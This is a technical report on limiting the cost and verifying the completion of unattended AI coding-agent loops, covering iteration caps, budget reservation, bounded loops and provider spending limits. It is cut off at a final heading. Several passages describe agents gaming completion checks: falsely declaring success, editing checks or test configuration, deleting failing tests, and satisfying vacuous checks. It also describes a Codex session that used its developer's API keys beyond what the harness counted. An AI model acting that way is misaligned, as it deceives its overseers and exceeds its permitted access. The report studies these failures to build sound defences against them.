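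An iteration cap is also a poor guide to cost when the context carries over from one iteration to the next. Suppose each iteration of the Ralph Loop plugin takes 40 turns of the size used in the first section's example. With caching, the input tokens cost $10.77 for five iterations and $37.45 for ten, so doubling the cap more than triples the input cost. In a shell loop that starts each iteration with an empty context, every iteration costs about the same.

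### What current tools let the user set

Anthropic's example for the Ralph Loop plugin uses `--max-iterations 10`. The plugin's listing mentions no default, so users should always set a limit. Kilo's *Ralph Wiggum* suggests 10 to 20 iterations for small tasks and 30 to 50 for large ones. It recommends starting at the low end to learn how many tokens the loop uses. Kilo reports no tests of these rules of thumb.

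Claude Code can cap a run's turns with `--max-turns` and its spending with `--max-budget-usd`. According to youcanbuildthings, in *How to Cap a Claude Code Loop's Spend*, the dollar limit works only in non-interactive runs, so it doesn't apply when someone types `/loop` into an ordinary session and goes to bed. Youcanbuildthings also claims that a run can't exceed the limit and shows one stopping at exactly $5.00 of $5.00, but that message is probably idealized, since calls rarely add up to such a round sum.

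Docker's *Budget* describes three settings in Docker Agent, an open-source program for running agents: `max_cost`, `max_tokens` and `max_time`. All three are unlimited by default. One example sets them to 50 cents, 100,000 tokens and ten minutes. All the agents in a run share one budget, so that a run can't increase its allowance by starting more subagents. Models without a known price don't count towards `max_cost`, although the program shows a warning.

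`max_tokens` adds up the input and output of every call. If cached input counts in full, the first section's example run would pass 100,000 tokens on its fifth turn. `max_time` adds up only the time agents spend working, so an eight-hour limit may not end the run eight hours after it started. It also won't interrupt a running command, so if the agent starts a test server that never exits, the run may wait for it well past the limit.

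Codex's nearest equivalent is a token budget for the run. mini-SWE-agent, a small open-source agent popular with researchers, has a `step_limit` for turns and a `cost_limit` for dollars. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) limited it to 120 commands, $5 and 40 minutes per request, and stopped any single command after two minutes, which would deal with the test server. The study also used OpenCode, another open-source agent, which has no built-in limit on steps or cost, so only the 40-minute limit applied.

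A dollar cap on one run doesn't limit the total spent by a script that keeps starting new runs. If the one-line Ralph loop launches Claude Code with a limit of $5, each pass can cost $5, and the shell then starts another. Docker's budget also resets with each new session. The script needs its own counter. For example, replacing `while :` with a loop from 1 to 10 caps the total at roughly ten times the limit on each run.

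### A limit written into the prompt

youcanbuildthings launches Claude Code with both a five-dollar flag and a goal that ends "or stop after 8 turns". Code enforces the flag. The turn limit depends on the small model that checks the goal, which has to count the turns in the conversation correctly and then decide that the run should end. In an ordinary prompt, the agent has to keep count itself while it works on something else, and compaction may remove the instruction from its context. If the model loses count, the harness will still carry out the ninth turn.

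Telling the agent about a limit helps even when the harness enforces it. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* had mini-SWE-agent show the model a running count of commands after each one. Without the count, agents tended to spend the whole budget exploring and submit nothing. *CodeClash* (2025), a benchmark in which models compete by improving their code over several rounds, also shows the agent how many turns and how much money it has used. An agent with ten turns left can then save its work so that a person can continue it in the morning.

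### Checking before a call and after it

A program can compare spending with the cap after each call, when it knows the cost, or it can estimate the next call's cost and reserve that amount before making the call.

```
# Check after the call
while the task is unfinished:
    if spent >= cap: stop
    cost = call_model()
    spent = spent + cost

# Check before the call
while the task is unfinished:
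    estimate = highest plausible cost of the next call
    if spent + reserved + estimate > cap: stop
    reserved = reserved + estimate
    cost = call_model()
    reserved = reserved - estimate
    spent = spent + cost
```

If the cap is checked after each call, an agent that has spent $19.99 of a $20 cap can make one more call, whatever it costs. A single agent can therefore exceed the cap by up to the price of one call. Late in the first section's 400-turn session, the input for one call costs about 17 cents normally and $4.09 if the cache has expired. Docker checks between turns, and its sample message shows a run stopped after spending $0.0312 against a $0.0300 cap. Docker advises users to leave some headroom.

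Checking the budget before each call keeps spending under the cap as long as the estimate is high enough. To be safe, the check has to assume that the cache might have expired and reserve about $4 for a call that will probably cost 17 cents, so it may stop the run with several dollars left. Most overnight users can tolerate either stopping early or going slightly over the cap, since they are worried about a bill of hundreds of dollars, not $24.

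### Ten subagents and one budget

Even a cautious check before each call doesn't prevent the race condition from the previous section, in which subagents share a budget. Suppose a run has $4 left and ten subagents are each about to make a call. The program estimates $1 per call, but each will actually cost 60 cents.

1. All ten subagents read the remaining budget and get $4.
2. Each compares its $1 estimate with $4 and goes ahead.
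3. The ten calls come back and cost $6 together, which is $2 more than the run had.

The remedy is a *lock*, which makes the comparison and the reservation a single step that only one subagent can perform at a time. The first subagent reserves $1 and leaves $3, and the fourth leaves nothing, so the other six have to wait or give up. When the first four calls finish and cost 60 cents each, the program releases the unused $1.60. Another subagent can then reserve $1, and after it finishes, one more can. Six of the ten calls run, for a total of $3.60. If the program had refused the other six subagents instead of letting them wait, only four calls would have run.

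Dividing the money among the subagents in advance also works, but with 40 cents each, none of them could reserve $1 and the run would do nothing.

### Khan's comparison of caps

Khan, whose catalogue of overruns appears in the previous section, tested six ways of enforcing a budget. The workload came from a reported failure in which an agent built with the LangGraph framework kept retrying. Three of the methods were step limits, in LangGraph and two other frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen. The fourth was a cost callback, a function that adds up the cost after each call and halts the run when the total passes the cap. The fifth was LiteLLM, a proxy between the agent and the provider, which did much the same from outside the program. The sixth was Khan's own *typed budget*, which reserves money before each call. It is written in Rust, whose compiler can reject a program that copies a budget or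 spends it twice.

With a cap of 2 cents on Claude Sonnet 4, every method overspent in all 30 runs except the typed budget, which never did. A second test used three cheaper models and a cap of about half a cent, with ten runs for most combinations. The table gives average spending as a percentage of the cap.

| Method | GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, limit of 20 steps | 118% | 881% | 606% |
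| CrewAI, limit of 5 iterations | 80% | 1,395% | No run completed |
| AutoGen, limit of 4 turns | 32% | 908% | 172% |
| Cost callback | 116% | 168% | 113% |
| LiteLLM proxy | 105% | 168% | 113% |
| Typed budget | 12% | 0% | 34% |

A step limit can't be relied on to keep a run's cost under a set amount, but Khan includes step limits because developers use them for that. In the tests, the same four turns in AutoGen cost 28 times as much on Claude Haiku 4.5 as on GPT-4o mini. With Llama in CrewAI, the step limit never took effect because the model kept producing malformed tool requests and the framework's own retries ran out first.

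The cost callback and the proxy exceeded their caps by a large percentage but a small sum. Reaching 168% of a half-cent cap means overspending by about a third of a cent, because one more call went through. The 30 out of 30 count shows that checking after the call reliably leads to overspending, but not that the excess is large. On a $20 cap, one extra call of that size would be too small to notice.

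The typed budget got its 0% on Claude Haiku 4.5 only by refusing the first call. In a separate set of runs with no cap, the same model finished after three steps and spent only 66% of what the cap would have allowed. The two sets aren't strictly comparable, but the typed budget may have blocked a job that would have fitted within the cap. A cruder Python version of the same method made estimates that were too low, and it spent 168% of the cap with Claude and 153% with Llama.

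For a single agent, the type system made no difference. A four-line Python counter using the same estimates also never overspent in 30 runs. So what prevents overspending is reserving the money before spending it, which anyone writing a harness can implement in an afternoon.

Khan then ran three subagents in parallel on Claude Haiku 4.5, where each call cost 23 units of a thousandth of a cent.

| Version | Cap | Subagents that ran | Spent | Runs over the cap |
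|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, no lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Python, with a lock | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Typed budget, split three ways | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Typed budget, split three ways | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

A fifth version, in Rust with an ordinary lock, also stayed under the cap every time, although it used a much shorter prompt. The unguarded version failed in every run because three times 23 is more than 60. Khan acknowledges that the thirty repeats are closer to one observation than to thirty, because the model was at its least random setting. The race was also built for the test rather than taken from a working product. It shows how a cap can be exceeded, and the arithmetic would be the same with larger sums.

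The guarded versions were safe partly because they did less. Two calls would have used 46 units, which is under the cap of 60, but the program reserved 31 units for each, and the total of 62 exceeded the cap. The typed budget adds protection against forgetting the lock, because the compiler rejects the unguarded version. This is of limited use to most developers for now, since none of the 21 projects in Khan's catalogue is written in Rust.

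Better evidence that reservation works comes from 160 runs on two models at various randomness settings. No run exceeded the cap, and the program never refused a call it should have allowed.

### The price of a cautious estimate

Khan's default estimate counts each byte in the prompt as one token, doubles the figure for Anthropic's models and adds the longest answer the caller allows. Since an English token is usually several bytes long, the estimate is deliberately far too high. Over 5,190 calls, the program reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, though the median was 2.5 times. Khan describes the usual range as four to six times. The doubling is justified because an undoubled estimate fell short by a factor of up to 1.88 on prompts with complicated tool descriptions.

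The program gives back the unused part of each reservation after the call, so the user doesn't pay four to six times as much. Near the end of the budget, though, it refuses tasks that the remaining money would cover. In one trial with Rig, a Rust framework for agents, Khan set a cap of 5 cents for 40 small tasks. The program completed 22, spent 4.04 cents and refused the remaining 18. It was reserving 5.64 times the actual cost at that point, or about 1.04 cents per task, and had only 0.96 cents left. With perfect estimates it could have completed about five more. On a large budget the unspent money is a small share of the total, unless many subagents hold reservations at the same time.

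A version of the estimate that adjusts to past calls was tighter, reserving a median of 2.1 times the cost. Using the provider's own token counts lowered this to about 1.0 to 1.1 times, but added one to two seconds to each call. Over 400 turns, the delay comes to about 13 minutes at most, which an overnight run can easily spare.

The guarantee fails for models that reason before answering. Providers bill for this reasoning even when they don't return it, and according to Khan it can amount to 5 to 50 times the visible answer. The estimate relies on a limit on answer length, which doesn't cover these hidden tokens. Khan recommends limiting the reasoning through the provider's settings and treating the program's cap as a second defense. Many overnight coding runs use such models, so the guarantee may not hold for most of them. A check after the call counts the hidden tokens if the provider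 reports them, which is a good reason to use both the estimate and the check.

Both checks depend on accurate usage reports. Khan simulated a provider that reported only half of what it billed, and 666 of 1,000 sessions went over the cap. The average excess across all sessions was 14%. When the provider reported only a fifth of what it billed, every session went over and the average excess was 138%. Comparing the count with the actual bill after every third call reduced that excess to 23%, but a user can only do this if the billing page is up to date.

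### Runs that a cap cuts short

A cap also stops runs that would have succeeded. Khan's tests hardly measure this, but studies of coding benchmarks do, because benchmarks include tests that check whether the agent solved the task. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) ran the Kimi K3 model on five tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects. A limit of 60 turns cut off 112 runs, even though the median run took only 12 to 38 turns, depending on the task. The study repeated those runs with a limit of 120, and 108 of them completed successfully.

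Each repeat was a new attempt, and some may have needed fewer than 60 turns the second time. Even so, the original limit had clearly stopped many runs that were slow rather than stuck. It affected runs with sparse task descriptions most, because they took more turns. A developer who writes a vague prompt therefore needs either a higher cap or a more detailed prompt.

*SWE-CI* (2026) tested 20 models on longer maintenance work with a maximum of 20 turns. It also calls these turns attempts, and they may be closer to what this report calls iterations. The weaker models tended to use all 20 without finishing, while the stronger ones finished the work and stopped early. *SWE-CI* concludes that extra turns can't make up for a lack of ability, but it kept the maximum at 20, so it didn't test whether the weaker models would have finished with more. Its finding sounds like the opposite of the previous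 study's, but the two are compatible if a higher cap helps a capable model that needs time and only adds to the bill of one that can't do the task.

The right cap also depends on the software around the model. *TurnCost* (Kumar, 2026) analyzed 600 published runs of two models in two open-source agents, 150 for each combination.

| Model and agent | Median turns | Middle half of the runs |
|---|---|---|
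| MiniMax-M2.5 in OpenHands | 60 | 44 to 80 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 in SWE-agent | 71 | 47 to 90 |
| Qwen3.5-122B in OpenHands | 97 | 85 to 112 |
| Qwen3.5-122B in SWE-agent | 134 | 114 to 159 |

A cap of 100 turns would have ended more than three quarters of the Qwen runs in SWE-agent and less than a quarter of either set of MiniMax runs. A developer who switches models and keeps the old cap could find many jobs unfinished in the morning.

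Kumar also found that the number of turns explained 84% of the variation in cost between runs (on a logarithmic scale), while the average size of the tool output explained 4%. Kumar applied one set of prices to every run, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the 28-fold difference in Khan's AutoGen test. The number of turns is a good proxy for cost as long as the model and its prices stay the same. Part of the relationship between turns and cost is true by definition, because every turn adds a call.

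When a run has more than one cap, one of them often causes nearly all the stops. *CodeClash* allowed agents 30 turns and $1 per round. Agents almost never reached the dollar limit, but certain models often used up their turns. The dollar limit guarded against a different failure, in which a model fills its context with entire files. In an unattended run, a second cap that rarely takes effect does no harm and can be worth having for the rare night when it's needed.

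Time limits show a similar trade-off. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues, 2026) simulated a system that gives each SWE-bench task to a small model first and passes it to a large one if the small one fails or runs out of time. The small model's limit ranged from 0 to 120 minutes. Very short limits stopped it on tasks it would have solved. The best result came at 120 minutes, with 16.4% less computing time than the large model alone, and 33.5% less on the easy tasks. That was the longest limit tried, so the results don't show at what point a longer one would stop helping.

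The average task took 84.5 minutes this way, compared with 41.6 for the large model alone, a delay that matters much less overnight than during the day. But the saving depends on knowing when the small model has failed. Zhou and colleagues used the benchmark's own tests to detect failure, and a developer with an ordinary project may have nothing as reliable.

### Setting a cap from trial runs

Because the right cap varies this much, the best way to choose one is to base it on a handful of supervised runs on similar tasks. Claude Code can report the cost of a non-interactive run in the `total_cost_usd` field, which a script can record after each run.

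*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) ran each problem four times and found that the most expensive run generally cost twice as much as the cheapest. Four runs give only a rough idea of the range, so a cap set at the highest cost among them would cut off a fair number of ordinary runs. If the next run is like the previous *n*, the chance that it will cost more than all of them is 1/(*n* + 1), which is one in five after four trials and one in twenty after nineteen.

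Suppose five trials take 34, 41, 45, 58 and 72 turns. The next run has about a one in six chance of needing more than 72, so a reasonable starting cap is double that, or 144. At the first section's prices, with caching, 72 turns cost up to about $5 including output, and 144 cost up to about $12. The caps are then 144 turns and $12 per task, though a run can overspend by a dollar or two if the harness checks only after each call.

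Ten such tasks in a night could then cost $120, but would cost about $29 if each took the median 45 turns. All ten would hit their caps only if they shared a fault, such as a test environment that no longer starts. A cap of perhaps $60 on the whole night allows for a few slow tasks and limits the loss from such a fault.

The trials have to use the same settings as the real run. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, moving from the lowest to the highest reasoning effort raised the median cost of a task by a factor of 3.6 to 6.5, so caps based on low-effort trials would be far too tight for a high-effort run. The harness also has to price cached text correctly. Kumar calculates that 98.6% of input tokens came from the cache under near-ideal conditions, and that ignoring this makes a run look about seven times as expensive as it is. With that error, a $12 cap would end the run after roughly $1.70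 of actual spending.

A cap that is too low does less harm if the agent saves its work as it goes. The user can resume the session in the morning with a higher limit. In the running example, the first call after resuming at 60 turns would have to write 140,000 tokens to the cache again, which would cost 70 cents. Losing the night's work time matters more, so an overnight user has reason to set the cap too high rather than too low, up to a sum that would be unpleasant but affordable.

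youcanbuildthings suggests testing the cap before relying on it. The test is to give the agent a deliberately large task, such as restyling every file in the project, with a limit of 50 cents, and watch it stop.

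## What can be proved before a run starts, and who decides that the work is done

A cap guarantees that a run will end, but not that the work will succeed. The agent may reach the cap with nothing finished, or stop earlier and report success when the work isn't done. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) prove an upper limit on the number of attempts a run can make, and measure how often the completion checks in their own software pass work that they should reject.

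### The bounded loop

A *bounded loop* consists of a worker (the coding agent), a completion check and a budget. The check reads the files the worker produces and tests whether they meet the requirement. The budget limits the number of attempts, as well as things like time and tokens. An attempt is one run of the worker followed by one run of the check, roughly one iteration of an outer loop.

The check must be a separate program that doesn't read the worker's account of what it did. Its code must be in files the worker can't change, which the developer lists before the run. The list should also cover the check's reference data and the test configuration, because a worker that can't edit a test may still be able to add a settings file that makes the test runner skip the test.

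In simplified form, the loop works like this:

```
attempts = 0
while attempts < limit:
    attempts = attempts + 1
    run the worker
    if a protected file has changed: stop (killed)
    verdict = run the check
    write the verdict to the log
    if verdict is "pass": stop (done)
    if verdict is "unable to judge": stop (error)
    if the last few attempts made no progress: stop (halted)
stop (halted)
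```

The counter goes up by one on each pass and nothing lowers it, so a limit of ten allows at most ten attempts. The proof assumes that the worker and the check always finish, so each attempt also needs a time limit.

Only one line of the procedure leads to "done", and it depends on the result of the check. An agent's claim to have finished has no effect because the procedure never uses it. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested workers that declared success without doing anything, edited the check or tampered with the test configuration, and none of them reached "done".

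If a check can't read a file that the agent wrote, it should reject the file so that the agent can try again. If the file is the check's own reference data, another attempt can't help, so the check should report "unable to judge" and the run should stop. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that 24 of their own checks reported "unable to judge" when the agent had produced an empty or malformed file. Overnight, that would end a run that one more attempt might have fixed.

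### When a later step reopens an earlier one

Many jobs have several steps, such as designing a database, writing the code that uses it, and testing the whole application. If the number of steps is fixed, each step has a limit on attempts, and the run never returns to a finished step, then the run must end, and its total attempts can't exceed the sum of the steps' limits. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Wei, 2026) proposes fixed plans of this kind, in which the dependencies between steps never form a circle.

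A failure in the third step often reveals a mistake in the first. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore allow a *repair*, which reopens an earlier step and everything that depends on it. The reopened steps get their full attempt limits back, since otherwise they might have no attempts left. But this undoes the guarantee, because if the third step keeps failing and reopening the first, the attempt counters keep resetting and the run can continue forever.

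A limit on repairs prevents this only if a repair can't reset the limit. Suppose each step were allowed two repairs and got that allowance back when reopened, just as it gets back its attempts. The third step could then reopen the first, recover its allowance and repeat the process without exceeding a limit. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead give the whole run a single repair budget that never resets. Their software counts repairs from the log because a counter in memory would return to zero if the program crashed and restarted.

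They blame the problem on giving each step its own budget, and their example is two steps that reopen each other. This explanation isn't quite right, because under their own definition only a later step can reopen an earlier one, and separate budgets would also run out eventually if nothing reset them. The single budget is still the better design because it is simpler and makes the worst case easy to calculate.

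The proof uses two numbers, the repairs left and the attempts left. A run with attempt limits of 5, 10 and 10 and a budget of two repairs starts with 25 attempts left. Each attempt lowers that number. A repair can raise it again, to 25 at most, but uses up one of the two repairs. The run must therefore end, just as a countdown timer must reach zero even though its seconds go back to 59 each time it loses a minute.

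If *R* is the repair budget and *m*₁, *m*₂, … are the attempt limits of the steps, the run makes at most

(*R* + 1) × (*m*₁ + *m*₂ + …)

attempts. In the example, that is 3 × 25 = 75, compared with 25 if the run allows no repairs. The formula assumes that every pass repeats every step. If both repairs reopened only the second and third steps, the maximum would be 25 + 20 + 20 = 65. The looser figure has the advantage that a user can work it out from the settings alone.

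### From attempts to dollars

To work out the most that 75 attempts can cost, the user also needs a spending cap for each attempt. If the harness stops each attempt at $5, the whole run costs at most $375, plus a small excess whenever an attempt's last call goes over its cap. This assumes the agent spends money only through calls the harness counts, which was not true of the Codex session that used its developer's API keys.

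The worst case, $375, is far above the likely cost. At the first section's prices, an attempt of 50 turns costs up to about $3.26 with caching, including output, so a job in which all three steps pass the first time costs about $10. A user who can't accept a possible $375 bill could start by lowering the repair budget, since each allowed repair adds $125 to the maximum.

Bhardwaj and colleagues call the loop's settings a "spend contract", but their proof about spending is a bound on elapsed time. They also provide a token limit, but give no figure in dollars. If the time limit is *W* and the check can take up to *G*, the run takes at most *W* + *G*. The run can exceed *W* because the software never cuts a check short, since an unfinished check gives no verdict. In the released version *G* equals *W*, so a run with a one-hour limit could take two hours.

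### A time limit that did almost nothing

The proofs describe a procedure, but the program that carries it out can still be wrong. Bhardwaj and colleagues discovered this with their own catalogue of 69 loops, all of which declared a time limit. The software checked the limit only before each attempt, so one loop with a limit of 120 seconds ran a single attempt for over 300 seconds, until an unrelated default setting stopped it.

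The limits were also unrealistic. In 65 of the 69 loops, the developers had allowed 60 seconds for ten attempts, or six seconds each. Real agents took a median of 48.3 seconds per attempt over 31 measurements, and the slowest took 270.6. The tests had never exposed this because their simulated worker finished in about 0.4 seconds. More than half of the measured attempts would have fitted within the 60 seconds, so Bhardwaj and colleagues exaggerate when they write that not even one would have. But few runs would have had time for a second attempt.

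They now allow 90 seconds per attempt, plus time to write a summary for whoever continues the work. They also recommend asking, for every limit, which test would fail if someone deleted the code that enforces it.

A limit can work as intended even when the agent does nothing useful. In an experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, an agent used up all four attempts on every task. The harness hadn't given it permission to write files, and with no one there to approve its requests, the agent's own software denied them automatically. The agent also saved work in its own scratch folder, where the check couldn't find it, and reported success. The check rejected every attempt, and the run halted as designed. The researchers nearly reported this as the agent's failure before they found the mistake in their setup. A developer who wakes up to four failed attempts should look for similar setup mistakes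 before blaming the model.

### Stopping when nothing changes

A *no-progress detector* ends a run after a set number of attempts without progress. If that number is three and runs are limited to ten attempts, a run that last makes progress on its second attempt ends after its fifth, which saves five attempts.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this with a simulated worker that stopped changing anything after zero, one, two or four attempts. The runs ended after three, four, five and seven attempts, as predicted. These four runs show that the software counts correctly, but not that it can detect when a real agent is stuck.

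Deciding what counts as progress is difficult. The detector checks for changes in the agent's files. An earlier version compared them with a snapshot from the start of the run, so once the agent had changed anything, every later attempt looked like progress and the detector never stopped the run. The corrected version can still miss a loop in which the agent repeatedly changes a line and changes it back.

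Macedo uses a better measure in an example where the agent's task is to raise test coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. The loop stops after two rounds without progress, and an agent that only rewrites the same line can't raise coverage. The number of failing tests would work similarly. But a difficult bug may need several attempts before either number improves, so a limit of two rounds could end a run that was about to succeed.

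Macedo also wants every loop to name how it ended: success, nothing to do, blocked, stalled or exhausted. An error or a spent budget should never count as success. These labels help the developer in the morning, because a blocked run probably needs an answer, while an exhausted one may only need a higher cap. Macedo classified fifty published loops by hand and found that 74% named their end states. He did not run the loops, so this shows what their designers intended, not how well they work.

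### A phrase, a second model or a separate program

| Method | Who decides | Evidence | If the task is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion phrase | The agent | Whatever the agent believes | The run continues to its cap, if the agent is honest |
| `/goal` | A small second model | The conversation | The model can end the run |
| Bounded loop | A separate program | The files | The run continues to its attempt limit or until the no-progress detector stops it |

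The Ralph Loop plugin ends when the agent prints an agreed phrase, such as "DONE" in Anthropic's example, which means the agent judges its own work. Panaversity's course page *ralph wiggum loop* explains that the plugin accepts only one phrase, matched exactly, so the agent can't use a second one to say that it is blocked. The page advises users to treat the phrase as a signal of success and to rely on the iteration cap for safety.

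According to *Ralph-wiggum is Bad and Anthropic Should Fix It*, the plugin forbids the agent in strong terms to print the completion phrase falsely, even if the agent believes the task is impossible. The agent can then end a hopeless run only by disobeying and falsely reporting success. Other harnesses also trust the agent to say when the work is done. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that DeepSeek published an open-source harness in August 2026 whose documentation calls completion "worker self-declaration" and leaves an independent evaluator for later.

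Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains that Claude Code's `/goal` also clears the goal if the second model judges it impossible, so a hopeless run can end before it reaches a cap. But that model judges only the conversation, most of which comes from the agent and its tools. When the agent writes that all tests pass, the model has real evidence of this only if the agent ran the tests and their output is in the conversation.

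A carefully worded condition helps. "The conversation shows the full test command, run after the last edit, with no failures" is stronger than "the tests pass", and follows Soldani's principle of trusting observed evidence over the agent's closing statement. The model might still overlook that, hours earlier, the agent deleted a test it couldn't get to pass.

The Cloud Codex's *Goodhart's Law Just Got a Slash Command* argues for writing the checks as code. If a `/goal` condition leaves out a requirement, Claude Code still reports the goal as achieved. The post says that in a coded check the gap shows up as a test that doesn't run or an assertion that doesn't compile. That is sometimes true, but the faulty checks in *Bounded Loops* ran without error and passed bad work.

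Macedo ranks deterministic checks, such as a program's exit code, highest, followed by rules such as a code linter, and then slower evidence from tests and deployment. A model's judgment ranks below these, and a person's approval, which isn't available overnight, ranks last. Of the fifty loops, 35 relied mainly on the top two levels and 11 on a model. Macedo warns users not to treat a model's opinion as if it were an exit code.

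A coded check and a model can be used together to decide whether the work is done. If both must accept the work, even a poor model can't let through bad work that the coded check would have stopped. The model can still reject good work, though, and each wrong rejection leads to another attempt. If either one could pass the work alone, the model could accept work that the coded check would have stopped.

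### Checks that pass bad work

The 69 loops cover software, law, finance, medicine and other fields. Each has a faulty file, an instruction to fix it and a check. To test the checks, Bhardwaj and colleagues used *mutation testing*. They damaged files that the checks had correctly passed, then ran the checks again.

This uncovered 47 defects in checks that had already passed review. In 34 cases a check accepted bad work, and 14 of those remained after a first attempt at a fix. In another 11, the check reported a rejection as an inability to judge, and in two it rejected good work. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe all 47 as checks satisfied by something missing, but the two wrong rejections in their own breakdown don't fit that description.

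The clearest example of that fault, which they call *vacuity*, is a check on a set of accounts that required debits to equal credits and every transaction to have a category. An empty ledger meets both conditions, so an agent could pass by deleting all the transactions. The prompt included an instruction not to delete any, but the check didn't enforce it.

Software tests can have the same flaw. A test that examines every item in a list passes if the list is empty. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 14 such tests in their own test suite. Three were security tests that still passed after the researchers disabled the tools the tests were supposed to examine. The remedy is to check first that the right material is there. The accounts check now looks for the original transactions by their identifiers.

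The other fault is *self-attestation*, in which whatever is being checked supplies the answer. For example, a check might read `tests_passed: true` from a report that the agent wrote. Requiring the report to exist and checking it strictly would not help, because the agent chose the value, so the check has to run the tests itself.

Bhardwaj and colleagues report three real cases, all in the software around the checks. Two commercial coding agents found them while reviewing the code. In one case, a test of an installer used a simulated version of Python that accepted every installation, although many real systems would have refused the installation. Three cases show that the fault exists, but not how common it is.

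### A perfect score, then 23.3%

After the repairs, the checks rejected all 209 damaged files. But the authors had used the same kinds of damage to find the faults in the checks, so the perfect score showed only that this set of files could expose no more of them. They then left the checks unchanged and damaged the files in a new way, keeping the structure but removing the content, for example by leaving every function in place but making it do nothing. The earlier, mechanical method had emptied files or replaced everything in them with filler.

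The checks wrongly passed 14 of 60 newly damaged files (23.3%, 95% confidence interval 14.4% to 35.4%). The first count was 21 of 67, but seven of those files still met their requirements and were excluded. For instance, one loop required tests without fixed waiting times, and empty tests have none. Three of the 14 wrong passes came from a known fault that the authors had fixed in one check but overlooked in three similar ones.

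The 23.3% figure is not an estimate of how much bad overnight work would pass a typical check, because real agents make different mistakes and Bhardwaj and colleagues wrote the loops, the checks and the damage themselves. They did not compare their system with any other framework. They also ran four commercial agents on four of the loops. All 16 runs passed on the first attempt, but the tasks were too easy to reveal much about difficult work.

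*Bounded Loops* and Macedo's paper are both preprints, and the figures in *Bounded Loops* contain small inconsistencies. For example, it excludes 11 of the 69 loops from its main test but reports 57 remaining instead of 58. Readers can check the proofs themselves. The measurements are good evidence that a check can pass review and stay in use while accepting bad work, but weak evidence of how often this happens elsewhere.

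### Retries give a weak check more chances to fail

Suppose a check wrongly passes 5% of bad attempts, and each error is independent of the others. The chance that it rejects ten bad attempts in a row is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so an agent that makes ten bad attempts has about a 40% chance of at least one false pass. With three bad attempts, the chance is about 14%. In general, with an error rate of α and *m* bad attempts, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − (1 − α)^*m*.

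The errors may not be independent. A deterministic check returns the same result on the same files, so an agent that submits the same bad work ten times has only one chance to get it through. The figure could also be worse than 40%, because the agent learns something from each rejection about what the check looks for and may eventually satisfy it without doing the job. Bhardwaj and colleagues propose measuring whether the error rate rises over successive attempts but haven't collected enough data to do so.

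Very high iteration caps are risky because they give an agent that can't do the job more chances at a false pass. A no-progress detector reduces both this risk and the cost.

If one model writes both the work and the check, the same blind spot can also affect both. A model that forgets to handle empty input may also forget to test for it. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite their own related study, in which two copies of one model worked in sequence. When either copy failed, both failed 90% of the time. That study didn't involve a model writing checks, but its result is a good reason not to rely only on tests that the agent wrote during the same run.

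Macedo recommends reserving some tests that the agent never works against, and confirming that each one fails on the faulty code before trusting a pass on the repaired code. A script can run these tests once, after the loop ends, without sending the result back to the agent. If the reserved tests also pass 5% of bad work, independently of the first check, the 40% chance of a false pass falls to 2%.

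## Spending limits set by providers, cloud services and employers

Iteration caps and completion checks usually run on the same machine as the agent. If that software crashes, miscounts or fails to record a charge, it can't stop the spending. The model provider can still stop it by refusing the agent's next call. An employer can do the same if all its agents reach the model through a *gateway*, a server that forwards every call and records who made it and what it cost.

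### Alerts and hard limits at OpenAI and Anthropic

Customers can easily mistake a spending alert for a limit. According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, a customer who enters a monthly amount must also turn on "Enforce a hard limit" before OpenAI will refuse any calls. OpenAI and Anthropic both let customers divide an account into projects (OpenAI) or workspaces (Anthropic), each with its own keys and limits.

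| Setting | Where it applies | What happens at the set amount |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI spend alert | Organization or project | OpenAI sends a message, and calls continue |
| OpenAI hard spend limit | Organization or project | OpenAI refuses calls until the next month or until someone raises the limit |
| Anthropic email notification | Workspace | Anthropic sends an email, and calls continue |
| Anthropic spend limit | Organization or workspace | Anthropic refuses calls until the limit resets or someone raises it |
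| Anthropic tier cap | Organization | Anthropic refuses calls until the next month or until it grants a higher cap |

OpenAI has changed at least twice whether its spending limits block requests or only trigger alerts. In May 2024, the programmer Simon Willison, in *OpenAI*, welcomed new project caps that blocked further requests once reached. Customers later complained in *Monthly Budget Limit Silently removed* that OpenAI had turned the organization-wide cap into an alert without notice. In *Project limits not being respected*, a user reported that OpenAI's support staff had confirmed the same about project limits. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists hard limits for organizations and projects as a new feature on 22 July 2026. Three days earlier, a Codex session had used its developer's API keys and pushed the month's bill past a $600 limit, so that limit was probably only an alert.

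Anthropic caps monthly spending even if the customer has never set a limit, and refuses calls once the cap is reached. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000 for its three standard tiers. These give new customers some protection, but Anthropic can automatically move an organization to a higher tier as it uses the API, so a developer who relied on the $1,000 cap could end up with a $200,000 one.

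Anthropic also limits how many tokens an organization can use per minute, but these limits are too high to control a bill. On the lowest standard tier, an organization can send Claude Opus 5.5 two million uncached input tokens and receive 400,000 output tokens every minute. At the prices in the first section, that costs $16 a minute, so a large group of agents could use up the $500 cap in about half an hour. On the highest tier, the maximum is $80 a minute, or $38,400 in eight hours, which is far below that tier's cap. Text read from the cache would add to both figures, because it doesn't count towards the per-minute limit.

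Claude Code usage may not count toward a spending limit on the default workspace that comes with each Anthropic account if the developer signs in with a Console account (Anthropic's account for API customers), though it does count toward the organization's limit. Anthropic's *Create and manage Workspaces in the Claude Console* explains that each API key belongs permanently to one workspace, so a developer can create a workspace for overnight runs, give it a low limit and use only its key.

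### How quickly the provider stops the spending

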